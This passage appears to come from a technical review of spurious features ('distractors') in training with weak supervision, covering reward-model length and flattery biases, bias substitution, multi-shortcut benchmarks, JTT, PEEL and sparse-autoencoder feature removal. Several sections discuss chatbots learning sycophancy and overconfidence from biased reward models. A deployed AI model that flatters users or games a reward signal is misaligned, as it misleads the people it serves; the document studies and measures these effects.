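| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% |

With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the writer, Crome reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench. On reWordBench, its accuracy was 19.8% lower in relative terms, compared with 21.5% lower for RRM. These drops are similar, so a large part of Crome's advantage seems to come from judging answers better in general. Neither benchmark reports length or flattery separately.

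Crome may be hard to use when the supervisor is weak, because it relies on a capable language model to decide what makes an answer better. In both experiments, that model was probably a better judge than the reward model it helped to train. Padding an answer takes much less judgement, so Bharadwaj and colleagues' approach should be easier to use with a weak supervisor. It still needs the original label to be right, since padding a wrongly rejected answer produces another wrong label.

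### When length is a merit

Long answers can contain more information, and lists can be easier to follow, so removing every effect of length or format would discard part of what people want. The same problem occurs with any distractor that overlaps with the intended concept.

Fein and colleagues reply that they aim to remove the effect of length only among equally correct answers, so a longer answer can still score higher for being correct. This works for mathematics, where anyone can check the answer, but they acknowledge that the trade-off is harder to measure in open-ended writing.

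Bharadwaj and colleagues use people's preferences as the target. A reward model should prefer lists as often as people do when nothing else changes, which in their data meant making no correction for lists. This criterion suits matters of taste, but it works poorly for flattery if the raters enjoy being flattered.

RRM removes only preferences that don't depend on the prompt, so a long answer can still win if the question calls for detail. Chen and colleagues account for this when they evaluate the chatbots by comparing answers of similar average length. Eight students preferred answers from chatbots trained with ODIN to answers from chatbots trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty.

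A small drop in agreement with raters is also only weak evidence that a method has removed something valuable. If raters choose some answers only because they are long, a better reward model has to disagree with them on those pairs. The 0.9-point drop in agreement with ODIN could therefore reflect a worse reward model or a better one, and only more careful labels could show which.

### Effects on other biases

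Correcting one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, explain how with a simple model. Suppose a reward model adds up an answer's length, confidence and quality, although only quality matters, and an engineer removes length from the sum. The chatbot's training includes a penalty of strength β for departing from its original behaviour. If the features follow a normal distribution, the removal changes the chatbot's averages by

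change in confidence = −Cov(length, confidence) / β

change in quality = −Cov(length, quality) / β

Removing the reward for length also changes traits that covary with length in the chatbot's original answers. The chatbot becomes more confident if its longer answers tended to be less confident, and its answers get worse if the longer ones tended to be better.

A fixed set of test answers may have different covariances, so it can't reveal these changes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a score computed only on such a set can be the same whether a correction succeeds, strengthens another bias or lowers quality, even if the true quality of every test answer is known. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers have to measure quality and the other biases in answers from chatbots trained before and after the correction.

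They did this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained it on a Skywork reward model's scores, subtracting a penalty proportional to the number of tokens, and ran each setting four times:

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
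| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Training without the length penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the loss of accuracy. The rise in confidence fits the explanation that one bias replaced another, since expressions of doubt take up words and reward models already penalise them. The loss of accuracy could have another cause, because a shorter answer leaves a small model less room to work out a fact. The experiment used one chatbot and one reward model, so it shows that one bias can replace another but not how often this happens.

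Length and sycophancy are also linked. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for the model and the prompt. According to the formula, penalising length should therefore increase sycophancy in such conversations, although doing so had no significant effect in the Llama experiment.

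There is little other evidence on whether correcting one bias changes the others. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on reducing biases learned from preferences. Five reported or later showed a loss of true quality in at least one setting. Twelve others found that the quality of the trained chatbot's answers improved, but they didn't track a stated set of other biases. None of the 30 measured the chatbot's confidence after the correction.

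Correcting several known biases together can reduce all of them. When Bharadwaj and colleagues pooled their training pairs for length, jargon and vagueness, the reward models' preference for longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, and for vagueness from about 61% to 38.5%. RewardBench accuracy fell by about 0.9 points. They left lists and flattery out of the pool and don't report whether those preferences changed.

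## Whether suppressing known distractors helps against unknown ones

Correcting one known distractor doesn't protect a model against the others, and it can lower accuracy on inputs where another distractor is misleading. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) compares this to the arcade game in which hitting one mole brings up the next. Its experiments, like nearly all the others on this question, used true labels.

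### Two distractors in UrbanCars

Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a set of composite images, to study two distractors at once. Each image has a car in the centre, a background behind it and another object to its right. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the 8,000 training images, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time. For example, a sedan might appear in an alley with a fire hydrant, and a truck on a forest road with a cow. Because the background and object vary independently, both are misleading in only 20 images (0.25%).

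An image classifier trained in the ordinary way scored 97.6% on test images in the same proportions. Its accuracy was 15.3 points lower on images where only the background was misleading, 11.2 points lower where only the object was, and 69.2 points lower where both were.

Li and colleagues then tried correction methods that used labels for the background, the object or both. They reported the results as gaps like these. Adding each gap to the model's overall accuracy gives its accuracy in each group:

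| Method | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, background labels | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, object labels | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Group DRO, both | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Subsampling, background labels | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Subsampling, object labels | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
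| Subsampling, both | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |

Correcting for one distractor raised accuracy on examples where that distractor was misleading and lowered it where only the other one was. Subsampling by object had the largest side effect, cutting accuracy from 82.3% to 32.9% where only the background was misleading. Last-layer retraining had a smaller side effect of the same kind. Accuracy where both distractors were misleading still rose in every case, though the smallest gain was only 2 points.

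Using labels for both distractors mostly avoided the side effect. But the smallest of the eight groups had only 10 images, so subsampling every group to that size left 80 of the 8,000 images, and overall accuracy fell to 71.1%.

Li and colleagues' own method trains a separate last layer for each distractor, on images in which that distractor has been altered, and another classifier sets each layer's weight. This cut the three gaps to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. The method needs no distractor labels, but someone has to list the distractors and know how to alter them.

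The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. In ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a watermark to the test pictures raised a classifier's accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points, and by 36 points when the classifier had been trained on images with altered textures or backgrounds. Li and colleagues interpret the larger increase as greater reliance on the watermark, but the category has only 50 test pictures, so the six-point difference amounts to three pictures.

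The result for CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, is more worrying for pretrained students. Its accuracy on cartons was 12 to 16 percentage points higher when the images had a watermark, even though it was not trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks on carton pictures in a web collection used to pretrain some versions of CLIP. A strong student may therefore have learned distractors in pretraining that nobody knows to suppress.

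### Why covering one distractor can hurt

Alavi explains the side effect with the simplified linear model introduced earlier, in which each feature's salience depends on how often it agrees with the label or on its magnitude. A distractor is covered if training replaces it at random in every example and keeps the label. The model then gives it no weight, while the other features keep the same weights relative to one another. Each input has a margin:

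margin = salience of the intended concept + salience of uncovered distractors that point to the right answer − salience of uncovered distractors that point to the wrong one

The model is right when the margin is above zero. Suppose the concept has a salience of 1, distractor A has 2 and distractor B has 1.5. The table gives the margins for inputs where the concept itself points to the right answer:

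| | Nothing covered | A covered | B covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither misleads | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Only A misleads | 0.5 | 2.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Only B misleads | 1.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Both mislead | −2.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 1 |

With all three features present, any two outweigh the third, so the model follows the majority. When only B is misleading, the concept and A outweigh it by 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5. Covering A removes its weight of 2 and lowers the margin to −0.5. B then outweighs the concept, so the model follows B on every input.

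The model's weight on B hasn't changed. B now does more damage because A no longer cancels it out.

Covering A still improves the worst case, from −2.5 to −0.5, but accuracy in that case stays at zero until B is covered too. If the four groups were equally common, covering A alone would lower overall accuracy from 75% to 50%.

The same reasoning applies to any number of distractors. Covering a distractor of salience s adds s to the margin in groups it misleads and subtracts s in groups it helps. A correctly classified group becomes misclassified if the distractor was helping it and the group's margin was at most s. In the worst group, every uncovered distractor misleads, so covering another can only help.

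Ordinary validation would make this process look harmful. If salience means agreement with the label, the three features have saliences of 73%, 88% and 82% on the training data. On new data of the same kind, the model is 91% accurate with nothing covered, 82% with A covered and 73% with both covered. An engineer who looked only at this accuracy would therefore cover nothing.

### When partial coverage is enough

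The model gets every group right if the concept's salience is greater than the total salience of the uncovered distractors, so some distractors can be left uncovered. For example, if the concept has a salience of 3 and four distractors have 2.5, 2, 1 and 0.5, covering the first leaves a total of 3.5, which is still more than 3. Covering the second as well leaves 1.5, so the model gets every group right with the last two uncovered. Covering the most salient distractors first always meets the condition with the fewest covered.

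This is the best theoretical reason to expect that suppressing known distractors will help against unknown ones. But suppression helps only by reducing the total that the concept has to outweigh. An engineer can't calculate that total when some distractors are unknown, so the condition explains why suppressing only some of them may succeed but doesn't show when to stop.

Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, give another reason why a short list may be enough. When training data come with many extra labels, such as a patient's age or the type of camera, the only ones that matter are those describing something that directly shapes the input. High sugar intake, for example, may predict diabetic eye disease, but it probably doesn't change a photograph of the retina except through the disease, so a model has no separate trace of it to exploit.

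Their method selects extra labels with two statistical tests. The first drops a label if it provides no information about the right answer once the other extra labels are known. The second keeps a remaining label only if the image still carries information about it once the right answer and the other labels are known. In a version of Waterbirds with two real distractors and ten irrelevant labels, the method identified the correct two in all ten simulations. It found both in only one simulation when the second test used raw images instead of a network's predictions from them.

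This result reduces the number of labels an engineer has to handle, but the engineer must still suppress every real distractor. The method also can't find a distractor that none of the extra labels describe.

### Experiments on coverage

Alavi tested the theory on a task of telling cats from dogs, with four artificial distractors in each image: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each distractor matched the label 95% of the time. A small network trained from scratch scored 99.2% on similar images, but its worst-group accuracy was zero.

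With all four distractors covered, worst-group accuracy reached 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% that this network could achieve from the animals alone. Of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy, 97.6% went in the direction the theory predicts. When Alavi covered a distractor that had been helping a group while another was still misleading it, the group's accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average.

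Groups whose misleading distractors were already covered lost 8.5 points, although they were predicted not to change. The network often misjudged the animal itself, and the remaining distractors had been correcting some of those mistakes.

The side effect was much smaller in a test with real photographs and a pretrained network. Alavi added a watermark to Waterbirds as a second distractor. The background matched the type of bird 95% of the time and the watermark 90%. Covering the background lowered accuracy where only the watermark misled from 97.3% to 93.5%. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy where only the background misled from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-group accuracy rose throughout:

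| Covered | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.5% |
| Watermark | 85.8% |
| Background | 93.4% |
| Both | 98.2% |

The pretrained network could already recognise birds well, so either kind of partial coverage was nearly enough. Covering both distractors but retraining only the last layer gave 95.7%. The same approach gave 19.0% on cats and dogs, which the network had barely learned. A strong pretrained student should be more like the bird case, at least for concepts it represents well.

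Larger pretrained models also relied less on the two distractors. Across six image models, worst-group accuracy without coverage ranged from 54.7% for the smallest to 85.4% for the largest. All six still relied on the distractors somewhat, and covering both raised worst-group accuracy to at least 97% for every model.

The most direct test of unknown distractors used eight on the cats and dogs. Alavi covered four and left the rest as stand-ins for distractors that nobody had found. The first two columns of results average over every group in which at least one distractor from that half misleads and all those from the other half help:

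| Covered | Some of the first four mislead | Some of the last four mislead | Worst group overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 89.7% | 0.0% |
| First four | 100.0% | 47.3% | 0.0% |
| Last four | 48.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| All eight | 71.7% | 72.5% | 68.6% |

Suppressing the first four distractors lowered accuracy by 42.4 points in groups where only the other four were misleading. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 of these 15 groups and rose in none. In each of the remaining four groups, only one distractor was misleading, and the other three unsuppressed distractors could still outweigh it. There was no sign that learning to ignore four distractors had taught the network to ignore distractors in general.

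This test was close to a worst case, because the distractors were all highly predictive and the network was poor at the real task. The effect also depends on how thoroughly training covers each distractor. In simulations of the linear model, editing half the examples left some weight on the covered distractors, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

Alavi found a small benefit from broad coverage in an experiment with text. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and models often rely on how many words the two share. Alavi trained BERT on 12 kinds of rewrites, which changed things such as length, style, names and word overlap. Accuracy on HANS, a test in which word overlap is often misleading, rose from 59.0% to 64.7%, but only to 59.4% with a third as much training on the rewrites.

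A method designed to counter word overlap, a known problem, reached 69.8%. Its lead over the rewrites was larger in the hardest of the test's six categories, where it scored 38.7%, the rewrites 9.5%, and ordinary training 5.8%. Some of the rewrites changed word overlap, but they rarely produced the misleading pairs that HANS contains, and using many kinds of edits did little to make up for not covering that distractor.

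### Accuracy lost by removing a distractor

Removing a distractor can also lower accuracy when the distractor adds no information beyond the other features. Khani and Liang demonstrate this in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*. In one experiment, they used 1,000 labelled images of two handwritten digits side by side to train a network to identify the left digit. The network also received the identity of the right digit as an input, and the two digits were the same 90% of the time.

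| | Digits match | Digits differ | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the extra input | 96.6% | 53.4% | 92.7% |
| Without it | 94.8% | 64.1% | 92.1% |

Small datasets leave many of a model's weights undetermined, and the distractor affects how training sets them. The resulting weights improve predictions on some inputs and worsen them on others. The accuracy lost by removing the distractor shrank as Khani and Liang added training data. Weak labels are usually easy to produce in large numbers, so this loss may be modest in weak-to-strong training.

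Khani and Liang also describe how removing one distractor can increase a model's reliance on another. Suppose a linear model is trained on one example where a genuine feature and two distractors all equal 1 and the target is 2. The solution with the smallest weights gives each feature a weight of 2/3. If one distractor is removed, the other two features each get a weight of 1. The remaining distractor's weight therefore grows by half, whereas in Alavi's model, removing a distractor only stops it from counteracting the other.

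The effect was small in a test on photographs, where a network learned to detect lipstick with earrings and hair colour as distractors. Removing hair colour lowered the network's accuracy from 37.0% to 33.3% on people who wore earrings but no lipstick.

Researchers don't yet know how either mechanism works in large pretrained models. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for weakening several shortcuts at once, lists how shortcuts interact as an open question. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* criticizes how researchers test such methods, because a test on known distractors can confirm that a model avoids them but can't show that it now uses the intended concept.

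### Why the training data can't identify the distractors

*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that no automatic method can find every distractor in the training data from inputs and labels alone, so engineers cannot avoid these problems that way. The paper treats a feature as genuine if its relationship with the label stays the same in every setting where the data could have been collected.

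Their example has two features. The first matches the label on 75% of the examples and the second on 85%, and the data come in equal parts from two unmarked settings. There are two ways this could have happened:

| | First feature matches the label | Second feature matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| If the first is genuine | 75% in both settings | 90% in one, 80% in the other |
| If the second is genuine | 80% in one, 70% in the other | 85% in both settings |

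Once the two settings are mixed, both possibilities give the same data, so no algorithm can tell them apart, however much data it has. Lin and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity exists whenever a distractor correlates with the label.

Alavi adds that if a concept and a distractor swapped roles, the right answers would reverse on every input where they disagree. Any classifier's accuracies on those inputs before and after the swap therefore add up to 100%.

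Lin and colleagues confirmed this with coloured handwritten digits. In one dataset the digit's shape was the genuine feature and its colour the distractor, and in the other the roles were reversed. In the test data, the distractor matched the label only 10% of the time:

| Method | Accuracy when shape is genuine | Accuracy when colour is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
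| Emphasising a first model's mistakes (LfF) | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Guessing the settings from a first model (EIIL) | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Using the true settings (IRM) | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL appears to succeed on the first dataset, but its results on the second show that it simply favoured shape. Only IRM, which searches for a relationship that holds in every setting, did well on both, and it required information about which setting each example came from. Other information can also show which feature is the right one, such as the date or place of each example, edits that change one feature at a time, or some trusted labels. A student's pretraining can help too, if it happens to favour the right feature.

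Knowing the settings may not help when the labels are weak. In the two-feature example, the supervisor's average label is 0.4C + 0.6D in every setting, however often C and D agree. A method that looks for stable relationships would therefore treat the supervisor's reliance on D as genuine.

### Coverage with weak labels

Nobody appears to have tested partial coverage on labels from a weaker supervisor, but Alavi's theory suggests that fewer distractors can safely stay uncovered with such labels. Part of the theory deals with faulty edits that change the concept but keep the old label, such as swapping one bird for another. The resulting examples have labels that contradict the concept but still match the distractors. A supervisor that relies on distractors produces similar examples.

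If the concept always matches the true label, the student gets every group right as long as the share of these errors is below

1 / (1 + e^R)

where R is the total salience of the uncovered distractors. The table gives this limit for distractors that each match the weak labels equally often:

| Uncovered distractors | Each matches 70% of labels | Each matches 80% | Each matches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
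| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 7.3% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

When a supervisor copies distractors, its errors use up the allowance, and the distractors match the labels more often, which lowers the limit. With an error rate of 5%, a student can tolerate three uncovered distractors that match 70% of the labels, two that match 80%, or one that matches 90%.

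Alavi's experiment with faulty edits is the closest available test of this question. In the bird photographs, 5% of the training images were edited to show the wrong type of bird but kept their labels. When the background was covered and the watermark was left alone, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. When both were covered, worst-group accuracy was still 85.9% even with the wrong bird in 10% of the images.

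The original formula predicted limits of 10% and 50%, which were too high. A correction for the unequal numbers of land and water birds gave 3% and 21%, close to where performance broke down, but Alavi derived the correction after seeing the first prediction fail.

Networks that fit every training example may be even more fragile. In a linear simulation where the uncovered distractors matched every label, one faulty example among 1,000 reduced worst-group accuracy to zero once the model had fitted it. Regularization restored some tolerance of faulty examples.

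These limits assume that the features vary independently among examples with the same label. Real distractors often occur together, which can make partial coverage better or worse than the formula suggests. Suppose we add a second distractor, E, to the two-feature example. The supervisor copies C with probability 0.25, D with probability 0.4 and E with probability 0.35. D and E each agree with C on 80% of inputs, so the supervisor is 85% accurate. A least-squares student weights each feature by the probability that the supervisor copies it, which amounts to a majority vote.

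The engineer now covers D by randomising it in the inputs while keeping the supervisor's labels. The student can no longer see the original D, but 40% of the labels still come from it. The student attributes those labels to whichever remaining features predict D:

| | D and E mislead independently | D and E agree on 95% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on C after covering D | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Weight on E after covering D | 0.35 | 0.69 |
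| Student accuracy before covering D | 96% | 82.5% |
| Student accuracy after covering D | 100% | 80% |

In the first case, C is the best remaining predictor of D, so covering D strengthens C, the intended concept, and the student reaches perfect accuracy. In the second, E takes over most of D's influence, and the student answers E every time. Length and formatting could behave like this in preference data, because long answers often contain lists. An engineer who has dealt with one distractor should therefore look for others that usually accompany it.

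If the engineer randomises D before the supervisor labels the inputs, the labels will follow the new values of D, and the student will learn to rely on D again.

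## Searching for distractors nobody has named

An engineer who can't name a distractor can still look for signs of one. A model that relies on a distractor makes mistakes when the usual correlation breaks, changes its output when someone edits the distractor, and has internal features that respond to it. Researchers have built search methods around each sign but tested them on true labels. Lin and colleagues proved that inputs and labels alone can't identify a distractor, so each method also needs an assumption or outside judgement. Weak labels can undermine both the assumption and the judgement.

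### Upweighting a first model's mistakes

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, assume that a model learns an easy distractor before it learns the intended concept, so its early mistakes are mostly minority examples. Their method, JTT, works as follows:

1. Train a model in the usual way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a new model on all the data, repeating each of those examples many times.

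*Learning from Failure* (2020) describes an earlier method, LfF, that trains both models at once. The first model's loss emphasises examples that it already finds easy, which makes it more biased. The second model gives each example the weight

log p₁ / (log p₁ + log p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the first and second models give to the label. If p₂ is 0.5, the weight is 0.81 when p₁ is 0.05 and 0.07 when p₁ is 0.95. As *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias* (2023) explains, LfF assumes that a distractor does harm only if it is easier to learn than the intended concept.

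The table gives worst-group accuracy with true labels:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO, with known groups | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

JTT works mainly by rebalancing the groups. Water birds on land made up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training images but 19.1% of the first model's mistakes. Swapping each mistake for a random image from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points.

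JTT can still reduce a model's reliance on one distractor while increasing its reliance on another. In Alavi's tests on UrbanCars, JTT cut the accuracy loss from 8.3 points to 1.2 on images where only the background is misleading, but increased it from 10.1 points to 16.4 on images where only the object is misleading.

With weak labels, a "mistake" is only a disagreement between the model and the supervisor, and either may be right. The table shows three versions of the two-feature example, in which C and D agree on 80% of inputs. In the last row, each disagreement has ten times its usual weight.

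| | Supervisor uses C 40% of the time, D 60% | Supervisor uses C 60%, D 40% | Supervisor uses only C, with 12% random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model answers | D | C | C |
| Disagreements with the labels | 8% of inputs | 8% of inputs | 12% of inputs |
| Who is right when they disagree | Supervisor | First model | First model |
| Student accuracy, ordinary training | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Student accuracy, after upweighting | 100% | 80% | 0% |

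If the first model follows D, every disagreement is a correct label on a minority input, and a weight above 1.5 makes the student answer C. But if it follows C, every disagreement is one of the supervisor's errors, and the same weight makes the student answer D. With random errors, a weight above about 7 makes wrong labels outweigh right ones for every kind of input, so the student learns to give the opposite of the right answer.

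The first two columns describe the same training data with C and D swapped, so an engineer could not tell from the data whether upweighting will help.

Early stopping adds another risk, because a model can follow C early in training even when the supervisor favours D. If JTT collected the model's mistakes at that point, they would be the 12% of examples whose labels are wrong, and upweighting them would push the student further towards D.

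The examples that LfF's first model finds hard could also be either minority cases or wrong labels, and with a weak supervisor they are probably a mixture. According to *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (2022), researchers originally proposed that model's loss for noisy labels, because it fits easy, clean examples first and memorises hard, mislabelled ones slowly. LfF uses the loss to find hard examples and give them more weight, whereas the confidence-based retraining described earlier uses it to give them less weight.

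### Editing inputs and measuring the response

Alavi's search method, PEEL, changes one feature of the input at a time and measures how the model responds. The name stands for propose, edit, evaluate and learn:

1. List candidate edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply each edit to held-out inputs, and keep the results that an automatic validator accepts as still showing the same class.
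3. Measure how far each kind of edit moves the model's output on average. Keep those that move it significantly more than harmless edits do, such as flipping or cropping the image.
4. Audit a sample of each remaining kind, typically 50 edits. Discard the kind if, allowing for chance, more than 15% of its edits could have changed the true class.
5. Retrain the model on inputs with the surviving edits applied at random. Repeat until no candidate moves the output more than the harmless edits do.

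The third step measures how strongly the model favors one class over another, which can change even when its answer doesn't. This matters when there are many distractors. On cats and dogs with eight distractors, PEEL's measure found all eight, while a search that counted changed answers found nothing in three of five runs, because the other seven distractors usually kept the answer the same when one was edited.

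The audit is needed because an edit that changes the true class also changes the output. Alavi deliberately included such an edit, pasting in the other type of bird while keeping the label. It passed the third step but failed the audit, where all 50 sampled edits were wrong. On Waterbirds with a watermark, PEEL reached a worst-group accuracy of 98.2% with the audit and 85.6% without it. On the cats and dogs with four distractors, the figures were 71.3% and 60.8%.

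Faulty edits do so much damage because they teach the model to ignore the bird. When Alavi randomised only the background and 5% of the training images contained the wrong bird, the model classified 18% of bird-swapped test images by the bird, down from 90%. PEEL's retraining also rewards the model for giving the same prediction before and after an edit, which makes faulty edits more harmful. With both distractors randomised and 10% faulty edits, dropping this reward raised worst-group accuracy from 85.9% to 96.9%.

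MD-PEEL, the mistake-driven version, generates its own list of candidate distractors. It compares held-out images that the model gets wrong or barely gets right with training images that it gets right most confidently. One AI model captions the images, and another turns the differences between the two groups into hypotheses, for example that the difficult images more often show the sea. MD-PEEL tests each hypothesis with either an exact edit from a ready-made library or an edit from an image generator.

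The table gives worst-group accuracy with true labels. Spawrious is a set of dog pictures in which breed correlates with location. DFR, the last-layer method described earlier, needs known groups.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | PEEL, hand-written list | MD-PEEL, exact edits | MD-PEEL, generated edits | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 89.6% |
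| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 94.0% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | n/a | n/a | 42.8% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, one main location per breed | 55.1% | n/a | n/a | 73.2% | 71.9% |
| Spawrious, two locations per breed | 34.1% | n/a | n/a | 46.5% | 44.1% |

The impressive exact-edit results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the library contained only the benchmarks' own edits and MD-PEEL only had to match its hypotheses to a very short list. With generated edits, which are closer to a real search, it improved on ordinary training on every dataset except CelebA. It also did slightly better than DFR on Spawrious without using group labels.

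The image generator was the main weakness. Once Alavi protected the main object from changes, edits almost never damaged it, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. Without that protection, one generator altered the object in 75% to 81% of its edits, and the validator accepted many of those edits.

On CelebA, the distractor for blond hair is gender, which can't be cut out of a photograph the way a background can. In one run, MD-PEEL produced the correct hypothesis that the presence of a man mattered, but the audit rejected the edit because 11 of the 33 edited pictures appeared to show a different hair colour or a different person. That left edits to beards and to a sports-stadium background, and retraining on them lowered worst-group accuracy to 35.0%. In the other two runs, the audit rejected every hypothesis, so the model did not change.

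Alavi also tried to do without a list by training a network to generate edits that change the model's predictions. The network mostly painted over the object, and the validator accepted 79% to 92% of those edits. With a perfect validator, the network found almost no usable edits.

Searching didn't help with text either. In the word-overlap test described earlier, MD-PEEL found only stylistic features, and training on the rewrites it chose gave 62.8% accuracy, slightly less than training on all 12 kinds of rewrite.

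### Candidate edits from weak labels

PEEL's measure of the output doesn't use labels, so weak labels would mainly affect which candidates MD-PEEL proposes. In the two-feature example, among inputs the supervisor labels +1, the student's confident successes have both C and D at +1. If the student follows D, its mistakes have C at +1 and D at −1, so the comparison correctly identifies D. If it follows C, its mistakes have C at −1 and D at +1, so the comparison wrongly selects C, the intended concept.

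Another version of MD-PEEL finds difficult images without using labels, by selecting those where the model is least confident or where two training runs disagree. It confirmed the same edits as the labelled version in all nine runs with exact edits. Alavi still trained the models on true labels, so only the choice of images was label-free.

For the two-feature student, the label-free version reverses the result. A student that follows D is least confident when C disagrees with D. Among inputs it classifies as +1, the difficult ones therefore have C at −1, and the comparison identifies C. If the student follows C, the comparison identifies D. An engineer who ran both versions would find both features but still have to decide which was the distractor.

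MD-PEEL leaves that decision to the audit and to a language model, which drops hypotheses about the object itself. This works when everyone agrees which parts of an image are bird and which are background. With preference labels, the auditor would have to judge whether an edited answer was still as good as the original. A weak supervisor could probably judge this if the edit added padding, but might not be able to if it rewrote an argument.

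### Inspecting features inside the model

An engineer can also look for distractors among the model's internal features, which doesn't require editing any inputs. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ is the strength of that feature in the current input, b is a constant and ε is whatever the dictionary misses. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero, which tends to produce features that people can recognise. The researchers' method, SHIFT, then has four steps:

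1. Train a classifier in the usual way and estimate how much setting each feature to zero would change its predictions.
2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each influential feature most strongly and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same data.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on biographies of professors and nurses, using the small language model Pythia-70M. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender fitted the labels as well as profession did. The first step found 67 influential features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. They used extra unlabelled text to interpret the features but no further labels. The table shows accuracy on a balanced test set, where 50% on gender means that the classifier's answers carry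 no information about it:

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

These labels were correct, but a supervisor that judged only by gender would have given the same ones. Marks and colleagues designed SHIFT with a similar problem in mind. When people supervise a more capable model, their approval and the behaviour they want may predict the training labels equally well. SHIFT relies on a person's understanding of the features to separate the two, so it doesn't need examples where they differ.

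In the two-feature example, removing D's feature leaves C intact, whereas LEACE fitted on the same data leaves C − 0.6D. With D's feature removed, a linear student would answer C every time, even if its supervisor had used only D. But this works only if the dictionary has separate features for C and D and a person can tell them apart.

Marks and colleagues also tried inspecting individual neurons, but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them. Using the balanced labels to choose neurons still gave a worst-group accuracy of only 41.5%. Dictionaries are also incomplete. Theirs missed 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and inspecting its features would not reveal a distractor in the missing part.

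Better dictionaries may help. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trained specialised ones and reports that worst-group accuracy on the biographies rose from 76.0% to 88.5%. However, it used balanced labels to choose which features to remove, so the experiment shows that the dictionary contained the right features but not that a person would have picked them.

Other follow-up work reduces the effort of inspection. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model as the judge and improved biased classifiers built on Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) found the influential features faster than SHIFT and needed fewer of them. In both studies, the researchers already knew which distractor they wanted to remove, so the studies are good tests of removal but weaker evidence that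 inspection can discover a distractor.

Removing a few features may also have little effect if many others carry the same information. When *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suppressed eight selected features one at a time on aircraft photographs, the classifier's answers never changed.

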